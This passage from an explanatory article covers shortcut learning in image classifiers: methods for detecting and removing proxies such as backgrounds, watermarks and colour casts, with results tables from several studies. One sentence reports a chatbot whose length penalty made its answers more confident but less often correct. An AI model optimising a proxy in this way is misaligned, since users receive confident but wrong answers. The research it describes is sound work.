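The last row shows how much Just Train Twice depends on labels. Someone has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the pictures it gets wrong when training the second, and average accuracy is a poor guide to both choices. About 120 labelled pictures were enough for tuning, but with about 60, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. Even labelling 60 pictures by background requires someone to suspect already that the network relies on the background.

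Another approach is to change a training setting that doesn't refer to groups. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks relied less on proxies when each training step was larger. However, the opposite happened in the comparison of vision classifiers with artificial shortcuts, so the effect seems to depend on the data or the network.

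### Which gains hold up

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several of these methods with very little data. For most tasks, they had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, with only eight training and two validation pictures in each minority group. The exception was a real medical collection of ovarian follicle pictures, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of their nine settings.

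| Task (and proxy) | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Smiling (boldness of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Maturity of a follicle (its size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

The gains were unreliable with eight minority pictures and substantial for both methods with 93. But Delzer and Bender did not run either method under the conditions its inventors recommend. They had no spare data, so they retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen. In most settings the network classified all 32 of them correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. They also applied Group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training. The study did not include Waterbirds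 or Just Train Twice, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it suggests that those results depend on having enough minority examples.

Choosing settings was also difficult. With two validation pictures in a minority group, measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that generally gets half of such pictures right has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100%.

Even a successful repair may fail under new conditions, as with the chest X-ray models whose fairness did not carry over to other hospitals. Jo (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, reports that existing methods consistently fail when the minority group itself changes between training and use.

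### What heatmaps miss

To find a proxy nobody has thought of, people often start with a saliency map, or heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output score and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

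This works well for a proxy with its own place in the picture, such as a watermark or the snow behind a husky, but badly for one spread over the whole picture. Suppose a network scores tissue slides by their average redness, and one slide has a redness of 0.6 everywhere while another has 0.5. Every pixel contributes an equal share of its slide's score, so a map of the shares looks the same for both slides, although colour is the only thing the network uses. On a real slide, the map might highlight the cells whether the network was using their shape or their tint. Delzer and Bender point out that overlapping features, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are especially hard to tell apart.

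A single heatmap can also miss the proxy if that image doesn't contain it. Spectral relevance analysis addresses this by computing heatmaps for a whole dataset and sorting them into clusters for a person to inspect. It can use activity in the network's deeper layers as well as pixels, so it can sometimes separate features that overlap in the image.

In Delzer and Bender's tests, the clusters were consistently accurate only for the simplest proxy, background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the pictures that the method placed in one minority group belonged there. For gender, the researchers got no usable clusters. Automatic sorting almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand, with the advantage of knowing what they were looking for.

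### Generated pictures and expert reviewers

A heatmap shows where a network is looking but not what it responds to there. Generated counterfactuals can show the second, as in the audit of skin-cancer classifiers. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe how a team at Google applied a similar method to eye photographs and chest X-rays:

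1. The team trained a classifier, or took an existing one, and made no further changes to it.
2. They trained an image generator to copy each picture realistically, in such a way that the classifier gave the copy the same probability as the original.
3. They used the generator to change one attribute of a picture at a time, and kept the attributes that most affected the classifier's output.
4. A panel that included clinicians and social scientists looked at the altered pictures, described what had changed and discussed possible reasons.

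As a check, the team included tasks where doctors already know some of the signs, and the method found known signs such as the spoke-like streaks of a cataract. It also found that thicker, denser eyeliner lowered the predicted level of haemoglobin, a protein in the blood. Women wear eye make-up more often than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a proxy for sex. Probably no one would have thought to include eyeliner in a list of attributes to check.

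Another classifier predicted higher long-term blood sugar when the edge of the eyelid was paler. This could be a real sign, because earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the oil glands there. A heatmap might highlight the edge of the eyelid in both cases, but it wouldn't show that one classifier responded to make-up and the other to pale skin.

The method also gives a possible, partial explanation of how networks recognise race from chest X-rays. One attribute that affected the prediction looked like a change in the position of the collarbones. Collarbone position differs between X-rays taken standing up and lying in bed, and the team confirmed that the racial mix of patients differed between these two kinds of X-ray in their data. This may be only one of many clues. Lang and Cole-Lewis caution that the method generates hypotheses and can't establish why an attribute goes with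 a disease or a race.

Counterfactuals can also help with repair. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generator alters each picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. The teacher can do this without knowing the proxy, as long as it knows the right answer. Delzer and Bender found that this method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of their nine settings. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 63% over all nine, compared with 48% for Group DRO, 36% for last-layer retraining and 22% for ordinary training.

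These results probably overstate how well the method works. Its teacher was another network, trained on data without the correlation, which designers with this problem don't have. A human expert in that role would have had to judge about 4,000 generated pictures for a dataset of 1,000. Bender also helped to develop the method, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful. In one version of the tissue task, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

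### Locating a proxy inside the network

Switching off a neuron can remove a reliance on a proxy if that neuron responds only to the proxy. But disconnecting neurons did little to reduce the skin classifier's reliance on calibration charts, because many of its neurons responded to both the chart and the lesion. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs another network's activations through a larger layer of its own, can help separate such mixtures. A penalty keeps most of that layer's units near zero, so each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

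Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's last layer. They measured how strongly each unit's activity correlated with the presence of the proxy in labelled pictures, then set the most correlated 1% of units to zero. The classifier then used the reconstructed activations without retraining. The proxies were backgrounds for the birds and coloured bandages for the skin images. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled pictures per group.

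| Network and pictures | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Units switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |

With ResNet-50, switching off the autoencoder's units did much better than last-layer retraining on skin lesions. But with 200 labelled pictures per group, last-layer retraining nearly matched it, at 73.0% compared with 74.8%. The autoencoder's main advantage there was needing fewer labels. It did worse than last-layer retraining on Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older and simpler network, so its units don't always separate the proxy cleanly.

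Delzer and Bender tested a simpler version of the same idea, which looks for a direction in the activations instead of individual units. To find the direction, their method takes the average activations of pictures with the proxy and subtracts the average for pictures of the same class without it. It then removes that direction from every picture's activations. This raised average accuracy across groups in all nine settings, but the best layer to edit was hard to predict. In one version of the blond-hair task, editing layer 1 worked best on the validation pictures, while editing layer 6 worked best on the test pictures.

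Both methods use labels to find the proxy. Without labels, a person has to look at the pictures that activate a unit, or fall into a cluster, and recognise what they have in common, which isn't always possible. In the follicle pictures, the clusters only loosely matched size, the known proxy. Delzer and Bender suspected that the network might also have been using another feature, but they could not tell whether it existed or what it was.

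Counterfactual generators also miss some of the features that networks rely on. Their designers want realistic changes that people can notice, so they try to avoid the tiny pixel changes that produce adversarial examples. But networks use some predictive patterns of that kind, and an expert panel would never see them.

### When one proxy replaces another

Removing a proxy can make a model depend more on a different one. In the earlier example, ink matched the diagnosis for 95% of moles and an irregular border for 90%. Suppose a ruler in the picture also matches it for 92%, and the three are independent among moles with the same diagnosis. The best rule chooses the diagnosis that at least two of the three indicate. If someone removes the ink from every picture and retrains the model, the best rule follows the ruler whenever the ruler and the border disagree.

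| Accuracy | Original clinics | Clinic where the ink's link reverses | Clinic where the ruler's link reverses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ink, ruler and border | 98% | 84% | 87% |
| Ink removed | 92% | 92% | 8% |

Removing the ink helps at the clinic where ink is misleading. But it makes the model almost useless at the clinic where the ruler is misleading, because the ink and the border together had outweighed the ruler. Removing the ruler too would give 90% accuracy at all three clinics.

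The clearest measured case is the chatbot that Lamparth and colleagues trained with a penalty for length. The penalty made its answers shorter but also more confident and less often right. The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. While looking for the proxies they had planted, Delzer and Bender found two others. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all of these were in the healthy class. In the blond-hair task, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. A repair could have made the classifiers rely more on either proxy, but the researchers had no labels for them and did not test this.

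### Changing the data

Designers can also weaken a correlation before training. When Kirichenko and colleagues made a set of Waterbirds pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, a model trained in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, about as good as the best repairs.

Real photographs are harder to balance. If they had the same proportions as Waterbirds, only one waterbird in 20 would be on land. Matching the 1,057 waterbirds on water would take 1,001 more on land, so photographers would need about 20,000 new pictures of waterbirds. It is easier to discard pictures until the groups are equal, though keeping 56 from each group leaves only 224 of the original 4,795. Networks trained on equal groups like this still reached 89.1%, according to figures that Kirichenko and colleagues cite. Those networks had already trained on a large collection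 of everyday photographs, and a network trained from scratch on 224 pictures would probably do much worse.

Another option is to distort the pictures so that proxies are harder to extract. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training, which requires no labels for race, age or sex. This reduced the gaps in error rate by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, and the models still detected disease well. The effect for race was small, perhaps because information about race is spread throughout an X-ray and survives such distortions, or because the models weren't using race much to begin with.

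A clinic can use methods such as G-AUDIT to help choose which recorded attributes to balance, but it can also remove some correlations without identifying the proxy. If it has two scanners, it can assign patients to them at random. Apart from chance, disease is then unrelated to every difference between the scanners, including any that nobody has noticed. The clinic has to randomize before it collects the data, and randomizing can't separate traits that occur together in patients, such as BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability.
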